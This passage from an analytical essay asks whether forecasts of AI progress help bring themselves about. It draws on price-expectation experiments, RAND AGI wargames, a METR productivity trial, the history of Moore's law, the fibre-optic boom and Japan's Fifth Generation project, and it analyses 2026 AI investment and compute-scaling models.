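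Chance may also have mattered at the start, because participants had no earlier prices to go on and had to guess. Both positive groups whose first price was more than 20 points from 60 later swung strongly, while the three calm groups had all started closer. Seven groups are too few to establish this, and 50 rounds may be too few to tell where the prices would have ended up. In their 2004 report, Heemeijer and colleagues thought most of the swings were dying down and the groups might eventually have reached 60.

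#### How strong the feedback has to be

In a well-known guessing game, players try to name two thirds of the group's average guess. This is also positive feedback, with a strength of 0.67, yet players typically get close to the equilibrium in four or five rounds. The game differs from the Amsterdam markets in several other ways, so Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, ran new markets to find out which difference mattered. The table compares their three new versions with the original two.

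| Feedback strength | Groups | Payment | Participants knew the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 6 | By accuracy | No | Fast convergence to 60 |
| +0.95 | 7 | By accuracy | No | No convergence in 50 rounds |
| +0.95 | 6 | Winner takes all | No | No fast convergence |
| +0.95 | 6 | Winner takes all | Yes | No fast convergence |
| +0.67 | 6 | By accuracy | Yes | Fast convergence to 60 in all six |

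Weaker feedback apparently solved the problem, but neither competition nor knowledge of the formula did. The comparison is imperfect because the last version differs from each of the other positive ones in at least two respects. No group had strong positive feedback, payment by accuracy and the formula together. Feedback strength is still the most likely explanation, and the pattern matters for AI. In theory, repeated corrections settle down when feedback strength is between −1 and 1. Every row of the table is in that range, but at 0.95 people failed to settle in any useful time.

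Some participants in the winner-takes-all markets also submitted absurd forecasts, often 999 or 1,000. In a group of six, one such forecast raises the price by about 150 points when the others are forecasting 60. Half of the participants who knew the formula did this at least once, compared with 39% of those who didn't. Sonnemans and Tuinstra also describe an earlier share-market experiment with no upper limit on forecasts, in which prices rose to almost 16 times the value the dividends justified.

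They suggest that strong feedback represents highly speculative markets, where buyers care mainly about the resale price, and weak feedback represents shares that people hold more for the dividends. By that reasoning, forecasts should affect AI investment most when backers are counting on a higher valuation later, and less when they are counting on revenue the company already earns.

#### From prices to AI timelines

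Software turned every forecast in these markets into a trade, so the experiments show what happens once people act on their expectations. They don't test whether people do act on them, which matters for AI. Participants also had equal influence on the price, whereas some AI forecasters have more influence on AI progress than others. And participants learned the true price every round, but AGI arrives only once.

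Even so, the positive markets give a reason to be careful about relying on agreement among forecasters or a good short-term record as evidence. Participants who couldn't see each other's forecasts still converged on the same wrong price, because they were all extending the same price history in similar ways. AI forecasters also watch many of the same charts as one another. As for short-term records, if companies spend heavily on data centres because everyone expects heavy spending, a forecast of next year's spending can be nearly right every year without anyone learning whether the technology will repay it.

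### Policy advice with a twelve-month deadline

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises examine how people would act on their expectations, which the laboratory markets don't test. Participants hold a simulated national-security meeting and agree on advice for the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for government support.

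Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or countering China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

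The same announcement therefore pushed some participants towards racing and others towards restraint, as the race models would suggest.

The organisers didn't assign definitions or deadlines to participants at random, so the differences in advice came from beliefs that people brought with them or formed in discussion. Already favouring confrontation with China, for example, might have made someone quicker to accept that AGI would give a decisive advantage. A randomised version would assign people to groups at random, give each group the same briefing with a different date, say 12 months or ten years, and compare their advice. It would still only measure what people recommend in a game, where they don't have to defend a budget or answer to voters.

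The scenario also shows why a government can't easily take a developer's announcement at face value, since the company claimed to have AGI and asked for help in the same message. Participants had to judge whether the claim was true and whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic, and they wanted the government to have enough expertise of its own to do so. In the meantime, they often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would tend to bring AGI closer whether or not the claim was true. RAND has run similar exercises on other subjects. Another report with the main title *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 officials, analysts and specialists.

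### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Insiders often say they expect fast progress because AI is already speeding up their own work. A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a reason to check such impressions. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by 20%.

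The 19% slowdown is now dated, because METR measured it with the tools of early 2025. It also came from a small group of programmers working on code they already knew intimately, which left less for AI to add. METR later ran a second trial with newer tools, and the estimates suggested a speed-up. But many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so METR considered the new figures unreliable and likely to understate the benefit.

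The gap between impression and measurement still matters, because a programmer who uses AI for everything has nothing to compare it with. Sarma and colleagues note that evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes largely from researchers' own reports, and that those researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. The 2025 trial suggests that such reports could be wrong even when people have no reason to exaggerate. It doesn't show how large the error is today, or even that people still overestimate. A developer could find out by withholding its agents from a random sample of tasks, if its staff would accept that.

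## What earlier technologies show

Experiments can't easily reproduce the large budgets, rival companies and years of waiting that accompany real forecasts. The history of technology includes all of these, but it has no control group, so working out what a forecast changed requires another comparison, such as a time when nobody was following the forecast.

### Moore's law

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Putting more components (transistors and other circuit elements) on a chip made each component cheaper, until defects ruined too many chips. Moore estimated the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component in each of the previous few years. He found that this number had doubled annually, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.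 He had no more than five data points, and he later called the forecast "a wild extrapolation", according to *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022), an article by ASML, which makes machines for printing chips.

Moore had a commercial reason to want people to believe his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, he originally meant it to encourage customers to design their new computers around the most advanced chips. He didn't assume much new technology. Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that Moore thought manufacturers could reach 65,000 components per chip with existing methods, by making chips about as big as a snack-sized pizza.

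Manufacturers made the components smaller instead, and in 1975 a memory chip with almost 65,000 of them was about to go on sale. Moore, who had co-founded Intel in 1968, then revised his forecast. He calculated that the number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. Higher density had contributed a factor of 32, larger chips a factor of 20, and "cleverness", mostly better use of the chip's surface, a factor of about 100. He thought engineers could gain little more from cleverness, so he predicted that by the end of the 1970s the number would double only every two years.

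Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at MIT, explained this revision in a 2006 history of the law. Moore knew that companies were developing a new type of memory chip that would leave hardly any space to save. But background radiation disrupted these chips, and they failed. Growth slowed to the rate Moore had predicted, almost at once instead of around 1980. He told Mollick that his position let him know things "a year or two" before most people. The last point on his 1965 graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. Because of his inside knowledge, Moore foresaw a slowdown, but he also relied on a product that didn't work.

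#### How well the law fitted the record

Mollick argues that the law seems accurate largely because people kept changing it. The versions sound similar but differ greatly over ten years.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 forecast | 12 months | About 1,000-fold |
| Moore's 1975 revision | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Later popular version | 18 months | About 100-fold |
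| Mollick's fit to memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | About 25-fold |

The last row measures transistors per square millimetre, while the others count components per chip, which also rise when chips get bigger. Even so, a law that people quote with such different rates is hard to refute. Mollick found that his 26-month trend explained 76% of the variation among 43 memory chips, but he chose the rate after seeing the data, so the good fit doesn't show that anyone had predicted the trend.

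The best-known graph of Moore's law was also selective. Moore's 1975 version has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to what manufacturers could have made. Leaving those years out made sense in a graph of the technical frontier. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, republished the graph with a label that suggested it covered chips in general. Readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth, and other writers copied the graph widely.

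Noyce's articles fit the account in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), which treats Moore's law as a management tool. Lécuyer argues that Moore designed it to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beat other companies. Intel couldn't keep to the schedule alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, so that suppliers would believe in the next generation of chips and develop the equipment for it in time. OpenAI's forecast of its own computing capacity depends on outsiders in much the same way.

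Lécuyer and Mollick disagree less than they seem to. A forecast can be a useful management tool without describing the past accurately, and loose wording makes it easier to meet. But they give different impressions of the early years. Moore told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around the 1975 forecast. He was looking back 30 years, and he had some reason to be modest. It may also be that he was already promoting the law in 1975 but few people outside Intel were acting on it yet.

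#### From prediction to schedule

By the 1980s companies were acting on Moore's law. Flamm suggests that it had become a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company kept to the schedule because it believed its competitors would, even though a different schedule might have been more profitable if everyone had followed it. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes a 1996 interview in which Moore said much the same. He said that once something like this is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows that a company that leaves the curve will fall behind.

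Mollick's account of one generation of memory chips gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise. In the late 1970s American companies were late with their 64K chips because they had tried to include innovations meant for the next generation. When American companies had almost the whole market, such a delay would have postponed the whole generation. This time Japanese companies improved their existing designs and got to market almost two years before the Americans. The Japanese companies had recently completed a joint research programme, with $250 million from their government, and by 1983 they had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

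The schedule survived because a second group of companies could meet it. Belief in the law may have encouraged them, but the profits from memory chips would have too, and Mollick gives more weight to competition. The American companies suffered from trying to move too far ahead as well as from being late, so a shared schedule can slow down ambitious companies as well as speed up slow ones.

In 1987 the American government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. The industry then turned Moore's law into a formal plan. Its first national technology roadmap, published in 1992, set out which technologies future chips would need and when. Chipmakers and their suppliers agreed on the timing and directed extra research at whatever seemed most likely to cause a delay. Lécuyer writes that Moore and his associates set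 up the roadmaps and managed them in a way that strengthened Intel. The roadmap became international from the late 1990s, when industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined.

The roadmaps were influential, but their dates were often wrong. The 1994 edition forecast a new generation every three years, and the industry delivered the next one a year early. The 1997 edition used a two-year interval. The 1999 edition predicted a return to three years, but the industry again took two. A likely reason is that each company could see the date its rivals were working towards and had an incentive to beat it. If so, publishing the dates helped speed up progress, which made the dates wrong.

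In Flamm's model, the cost of a component falls by about 30% a year when a new generation arrives every three years, and by about 41% when one arrives every two years. After six years, the component would cost 12% of its original price on the slower schedule and 4% on the faster one. Memory prices actually fell by 64% a year in the late 1990s, but Flamm attributes much of that to temporary causes such as swings in demand and fiercer competition.

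Even the gap between 30% and 41% wasn't entirely due to the roadmap, because Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were also speeding up progress. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a date that suppliers believed.

#### Would it have happened anyway?

Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks progress was inevitable. Van Gerven (2023) sets out Rhines's case in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, because manufacturers learn from experience. Rhines plotted the cost of an electronic switch against the number ever made, from vacuum tubes to modern chips. With both axes logarithmic, he found a straight line that began long before Moore's forecast.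 Rhines predicts in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* that costs will keep falling after Moore's law becomes irrelevant.

This is a serious objection to the idea that Moore's forecast created the trend, but the forecast could still have affected its speed. The learning curve relates cost to total production and doesn't specify when that production happens. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, so costs halve after about three doublings. That takes about six years if total production doubles every two years, but only about three if a confident forecast persuades companies to build factories sooner and total production doubles every year. Scaling laws in AI don't specify dates either, so forecasts could affect the speed of AI progress in the same way.

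The forecast also depended on favorable physics. Many engineers expected transistors to work worse as they shrank, but Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology showed that they would work better. In the late 1970s, experts thought photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, would stop being useful by the mid-1980s. It lasted far longer, and some companies that had developed expensive alternatives turned out not to need them.

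Progress in chips also depended on customers. Moore told a National Academies symposium that an early study had predicted transistors would soon cost 60 cents each. By the time he spoke, a memory chip with about 65 million of them cost $8, making each one roughly five million times cheaper than predicted. The industry was by then earning $150 billion a year. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) puts its revenue growth at a hundredfold over Intel's lifetime. That income paid for each new generation of factories, so chipmakers didn't have to depend for decades on investors' faith in a distant result.

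By the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors no longer brought the same gains in speed and efficiency. In February 2016, *The chips are down for Moore's law* (Waldrop, 2016) reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. The last international semiconductor roadmap came out that summer. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) summarised its forecast that by 2021 manufacturers would find it uneconomical to make transistors smaller, though they could still fit more on a chip by stacking them. HPCwire noted that the roadmap also stated firmly that Moore's law would continue and criticised the media for repeatedly announcing its end. A white paper for the successor roadmap, IRDS (2016), forecast that shrinking would level off around 2024 instead.

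Chipmakers still produce denser chips, but more slowly and at greater expense. The people who wrote the roadmaps had strong reasons to keep to the old schedule and decades of practice coordinating around it, but they couldn't maintain it because of physical limits and rising costs.

This history affects how much weight to give forecasts based on hardware trends. Sarma and colleagues treat compute trends as a useful input to AI forecasts because those trends follow from hardware economics. Moore's law was the most reliable of them, and it depended partly on companies choosing to keep it true. Anyone who extends such a trend is also predicting that companies will keep choosing to sustain it and will be able to afford to.

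### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a company owned by the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance networks that connect smaller ones). UUNet carried more traffic than almost any other company, so outsiders had reason to trust its figure. But WorldCom also stood to gain from the claim, because it had shares to sell and networks to finance. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which allowed people to cite the government as a source.

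Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the rival telephone company AT&T, checked the claim against what they could learn about actual networks. They published their first results in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* in 1998, and Odlyzko kept updating them. The table compares their estimates for American backbones with what doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have produced.

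| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37.5 million |

Traffic was in fact roughly doubling every year. UUNet's figure had been nearly true for two exceptional years. Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, as the web spread and commercial networks replaced the government's, traffic grew about 90-fold, or doubled about every 112 days. People kept using the figure after growth slowed. By the end of 2000, anyone who had relied on it since 1996 would have overestimated traffic by a factor of more than 1,000.

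Rival carriers' measurements of their own traffic should have exposed the error. But a carrier whose traffic was only doubling each year might conclude that it was losing customers to UUNet, which would be a reason to build faster. As in the Amsterdam markets with positive feedback, people could share a mistake for years without seeing evidence that clearly contradicted it.

WorldCom, Qwest, Level 3, Global Crossing and others spent many billions of dollars on fibre-optic networks, much of it borrowed. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable in it, so companies laid many more strands than they needed at first. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send dozens of signals down a single strand in different colours of light, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By 2002 the industry was using only a few per cent of the fibre it had installed, and prices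 for long-distance capacity had collapsed.

Global Crossing, which had listed assets of more than $22 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false accounting at WorldCom, so its investors had been wrong about much more than the traffic claim.

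Companies would have built a good deal of fibre without UUNet's claim about traffic growth. Congress had opened the telephone business to more competition in 1996, investors were eager to fund anything connected with the internet, and traffic really was doubling every year, which would require much larger networks. Several carriers were each building for a large share of the same market, so some would have lost money even if UUNet had been right. The claim most likely made an ordinary boom bigger and helped companies keep borrowing after a more careful forecast would have stopped them, but nobody has shown how much of the spending it caused.

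The forecast strongly affected capacity but barely affected traffic, at least at first. Investors could pay for cables but couldn't make people use the internet a thousand times as much. An AI forecast can similarly lead to data centres full of chips without making the models good or useful enough to cover the cost of the hardware.

Buyers who acquired the cables cheaply put more of the strands into use over the following years, and the spare capacity made online video and cloud computing cheaper to offer. The original investors had in effect subsidised later users. A similar overinvestment in AI would probably leave less behind. Fibre lasts for decades and can carry more data when its owner replaces the equipment at each end, whereas an AI chip loses much of its value in a few years. Buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

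### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The new machines would reason by applying rules of logic to large stores of knowledge. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, with eight large electronics companies taking part. The ministry gave the project ten years.

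Japan's plans were unusually specific. The computers would perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, compared with perhaps 100,000 at best on existing machines. They would understand speech and answer questions in ordinary language. A translation system would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and get 90% of a text right, and people would handle the rest. These were targets for a research programme, but many people abroad treated them as a forecast of what Japan would have by the early 1990s.

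Japan's success with memory chips made this believable. In 1983, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum was a leading researcher on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and had co-founded companies to sell them. Much like the heads of AI developers today, he knew the field well and stood to gain if governments took his warning seriously.

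Governments took it seriously. Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference, and within months a committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom was working on a response. The resulting Alvey Programme began in 1983 with about £350 million for five years, including £200 million of public money. This was a sharp change from the 1970s, when the government cut support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

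In 1982, US computer and chip companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The following year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a Strategic Computing programme that it expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. In 1984, amid worry about Japanese competition, Congress passed a law that partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust rules. Flamm believes this law was important in making the later semiconductor roadmaps feasible, so the scare over the Fifth Generation may have indirectly helped sustain Moore's law.

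The Japanese government had spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project by the time it ended in the early 1990s. Its largest experimental machine reached 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. But the project never produced the promised translation and conversation, and industry had little use for the machines. Ordinary computers had improved so fast that specialised ones offered too little advantage to justify the trouble of programming them. The government eventually offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

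The American and British programmes also fell short of their more ambitious goals. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s and abandoned the self-driving vehicle, though some of its money supported speech-recognition research that later proved useful. The race therefore didn't produce what the Japanese plans had described. Computers that translate and converse well came decades later, and they learn from large amounts of data and use very little of the hand-built logic that the Japanese project depended on.

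Japan's announcement was probably the main cause of the British response, since Britain had been doing little and the Alvey committee followed so soon after the Tokyo conference. The American case is less clear. *Strategic Computing*, a 2002 history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes DARPA officials who already wanted a large computing programme and found the Japanese threat a useful argument in Congress. President Reagan was also increasing military spending generally. The announcement probably made the American programme larger or earlier.

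The rival governments committed themselves in 1982 and 1983, when the project was new and had few results. They were responding to its plans and to Japan's reputation. A government that waits for proof before responding to a rival's AI forecast may fall behind if the forecast is right, so it has reason to act even if it only half believes it. A forecast can therefore set off a race even if it later turns out to be wrong.

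### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have studied this process since the 1990s under the name "the sociology of expectations". Harro van Lente described its central mechanism in his 1993 dissertation, *Promising Technology*. Engineers or companies promise that a technology will be able to do something. If enough people accept the promise, funders and research managers put it on their agendas and divide it into specific requirements, such as getting a part to a certain size by a certain year. People then compete and cooperate to meet the requirements, and anyone who wants to do something else has to explain why. By then, people treat the original claim about what could happen as a target, and they count missing it as a failure.

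The semiconductor roadmaps went through nearly all of these steps in writing. Moore extrapolated a trend, suppliers and chipmakers came to expect it to continue, and a committee turned that expectation into a list of missing technologies with dates. OpenAI's March 2028 target could work the same way inside the company. Rivals may feel they need a target date of their own, and an investor may ask a developer without one whether it has fallen behind.

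*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, brought this research together. They argue that expectations attract money and allies, give people roles, and make a project seem legitimate before it has results. But when a field has raised money on promises it can't keep, it may lose support through disappointment that a more modest promise would have avoided, as AI researchers found when funding fell in the late 1980s.

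Borup and his co-authors also discuss a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found when he studied missile guidance. The people who produced the technical knowledge were often quite uncertain about it, because they knew how it was made. Managers and users who were committed to the technology but had no part in producing that knowledge were the most confident. People hostile to the technology were also uncertain. If that pattern holds in AI, "insider" is too broad a category, because a researcher who runs the experiments may be less sure of a timeline than the executive who announces it or the investor who relies on it.

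This research is better at explaining how a promise can come to bind people than at showing how often that happens or how large the effect is. Most of its evidence comes from case studies, and researchers tend to choose cases in which expectations visibly mattered.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

Moore's law, the fibre boom and the Fifth Generation project are all famous cases, which limits their value as evidence. Historians write about Moore's law because it lasted for decades, about the fibre boom's traffic claim because investors lost fortunes, and about the Fifth Generation because governments reacted to it. A forecast that nobody acted on leaves much less for historians to find, so a collection of famous cases will make forecasts look more influential than they usually are.

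Mollick's history of Moore's law describes two forecasts that few people outside the industry have heard of, one about the memory chip that misled Moore and the other about the end of photolithography. Well-informed insiders made both forecasts, and companies spent money based on each, but neither came true.

AI also has well-known failed forecasts, such as early pioneers' predictions that did not come true on time and a 2016 forecast about the end of radiology, but people remember these because they were bold and came from famous people. To estimate how often a forecast changes its own outcome, someone would have to list the forecasts made in a field over some period before checking their outcomes, and then find out which ones people had acted on, which nobody has done. The total number of forecasts matters because ten influential ones would be half of a list of 20 but only 1% of a list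 of 1,000.

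## What investment and computing data show

A forecast can bring powerful AI closer by attracting money, but only if companies turn the money into working chips and electricity, developers use enough of the resulting compute for research, and the research produces better models. Company accounts cover the middle steps well. The first step, from forecast to money, is the hardest to measure, because an investor who believed a forecast may have had other reasons to invest.

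### What the money buys

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the world's AI hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, was over $210 billion. That was 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and nearly as much as they spent in all of 2024. Since January, they have also raised their spending plans for the year.

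| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Sarma and colleagues put the companies' 2025 spending at more than $300 billion. That looks low, because Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $114 billion in the third quarter alone, so the full-year total was probably nearer $400 billion. The companies have so far told investors only that spending will rise a lot in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks it is likely to reach a combined $1 trillion that year.

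These spending figures are among the most reliable numbers in the chain, but the total depends on what one counts. In July, the data company FactSet estimated that the large cloud companies would spend about $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026). Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, AWS.

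More investment doesn't immediately produce more chips. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. When suppliers are already working at their limit, extra investment mostly raises prices until someone builds another factory or power station. A forecast published today can therefore do little to change how much compute exists next year, though it could affect the amount in 2030 much more.

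Developers have also promised to buy compute far into the future. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in an amended filing to sell shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about half of this falls before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue that would come to about $68 billion over a year if it stopped growing. Anthropic has therefore promised suppliers slightly more for those 12 months than it would take in at its present size, before paying its staff, so it is relying on growth, new capital or both.

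In the version Anthropic filed on 2 November, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments was conditional or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total left out another $150–175 billion of compute payments that Anthropic estimated it would make. Google's future purchase commitments are even larger, at $924 billion. Contracts like these keep the build-out going for a while even if people stop believing the forecasts behind it, much as carriers kept laying cable in the fibre boom.

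### What more compute should achieve

Scaling laws let a developer tell investors roughly what they will get for their money, which is unusual in research. In an interview quoted by Contrary Research, Amodei recalled that he and others went from OpenAI to Anthropic convinced that models would keep improving as developers gave them more compute, with "almost no end to this".

He had evidence for this. Amodei was one of the authors of a 2020 OpenAI paper which found that a language model's error in predicting text fell as a power of the compute used to train it:

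error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. A developer can show investors this trend line and extend it to the model it wants them to fund, which a drug company can't do for its next trial.

But investors want revenue, and an 11% lower error doesn't show whether a model can do a day's work. To forecast revenue, a developer also has to estimate how much useful ability the lower error will bring and how much that ability will add to sales. The evidence for each estimate is weaker than the evidence for the scaling law.

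The time horizon, a more practical measure of ability, is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested AI agents on software tasks and found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Training compute for leading models also grew very fast over those years, by four- to sixfold a year according to Sarma and colleagues, though outsiders have to estimate this because developers publish little about it.

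#### How much of the progress depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown therefore hurts twice, and the result is a simple rule:

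future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year halves it.

Suppose one developer's compute grows fourfold a year for three years and another's grows twofold. The first ends with 64 times its starting compute and the second with 8 times, which the first reached after 18 months. If fourfold growth goes with a horizon that doubles every seven months, an AI that starts with a horizon of one working day would reach about seven working weeks on the faster path and about six working days on the slower one.

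Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

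These dates are uncertain because the projection was made in 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note signs that the horizon has since been growing faster than the seven-month trend. OpenAI's later plan to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 still implies slower growth in power, at about 1.7-fold a year compared with threefold in 2025. Compute would grow faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

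To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used roughly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mostly from compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. That supports the model, but the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. In a version of the model that allows for this levelling off, a slowdown in compute growth delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

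#### Better algorithms and AI researchers

The 64-to-8 comparison counts only chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that better algorithms have had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. If algorithms kept improving at that pace for both developers, the slower one would be nine to ten months behind after three years instead of 18. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as the model assumes, the slower developer's algorithms would also improve more slowly, and it would still be 18 months behind.

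AI that does research itself could break the rule. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve the software without needing many more chips. Kwa and colleagues expect compute limits to slow the trend somewhat, but they also think AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up the later stages. A forecast that attracts money can affect progress a great deal if chips are the bottleneck, but if AI systems can take over the research with a modest stock of chips, the extra money matters mainly until they do.

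Even where chips are the bottleneck, forecasts would have to account for a large share of compute to bring a milestone forward by much. Suppose that without bold forecasts, developers would have had half as much compute at every point. They would be six months behind on the fourfold path, where compute doubles every six months, and a year behind on the twofold path. To bring a milestone forward by two years on the fourfold path, forecasts would have to account for about 94% of compute. A smaller share would be enough if forecasts kept compute growing faster than it otherwise would, because the lead would keep widening.

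### Why the companies spend

The main unknown is how much of the investment is due to forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of AGI attract investment partly because they are vague and distant. Nobody can check them soon, so they avoid the disappointment that follows ordinary hype. He bases this theory on statements and documents from AGI's promoters, and doesn't measure how much money the promises brought in. The theory fits some parts of the industry less well, since investors can check Anthropic's sales every quarter and OpenAI has set a target for March 2028.

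Revenue is the most obvious rival explanation for the spending. After the large technology companies reported their results in October 2026, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, concluded that demand for AI was "hot" and spending on it "monstrous". Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at both companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended his company's spending by predicting that AWS would grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald found no uses of the word "superintelligence" on the Amazon and Google earnings calls. Executives may avoid the word because it makes shareholders nervous, but they publicly justify the spending by pointing to customers.

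Revenue can't fully explain the spending, because the companies are spending well ahead of it. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Meta has told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of compute to run and should become profitable once it is cheaper to run and sells more. So all these companies are acting on forecasts of some kind, but a company could expect customers to rent more servers without having any opinion on whether AGI will arrive by 2028.

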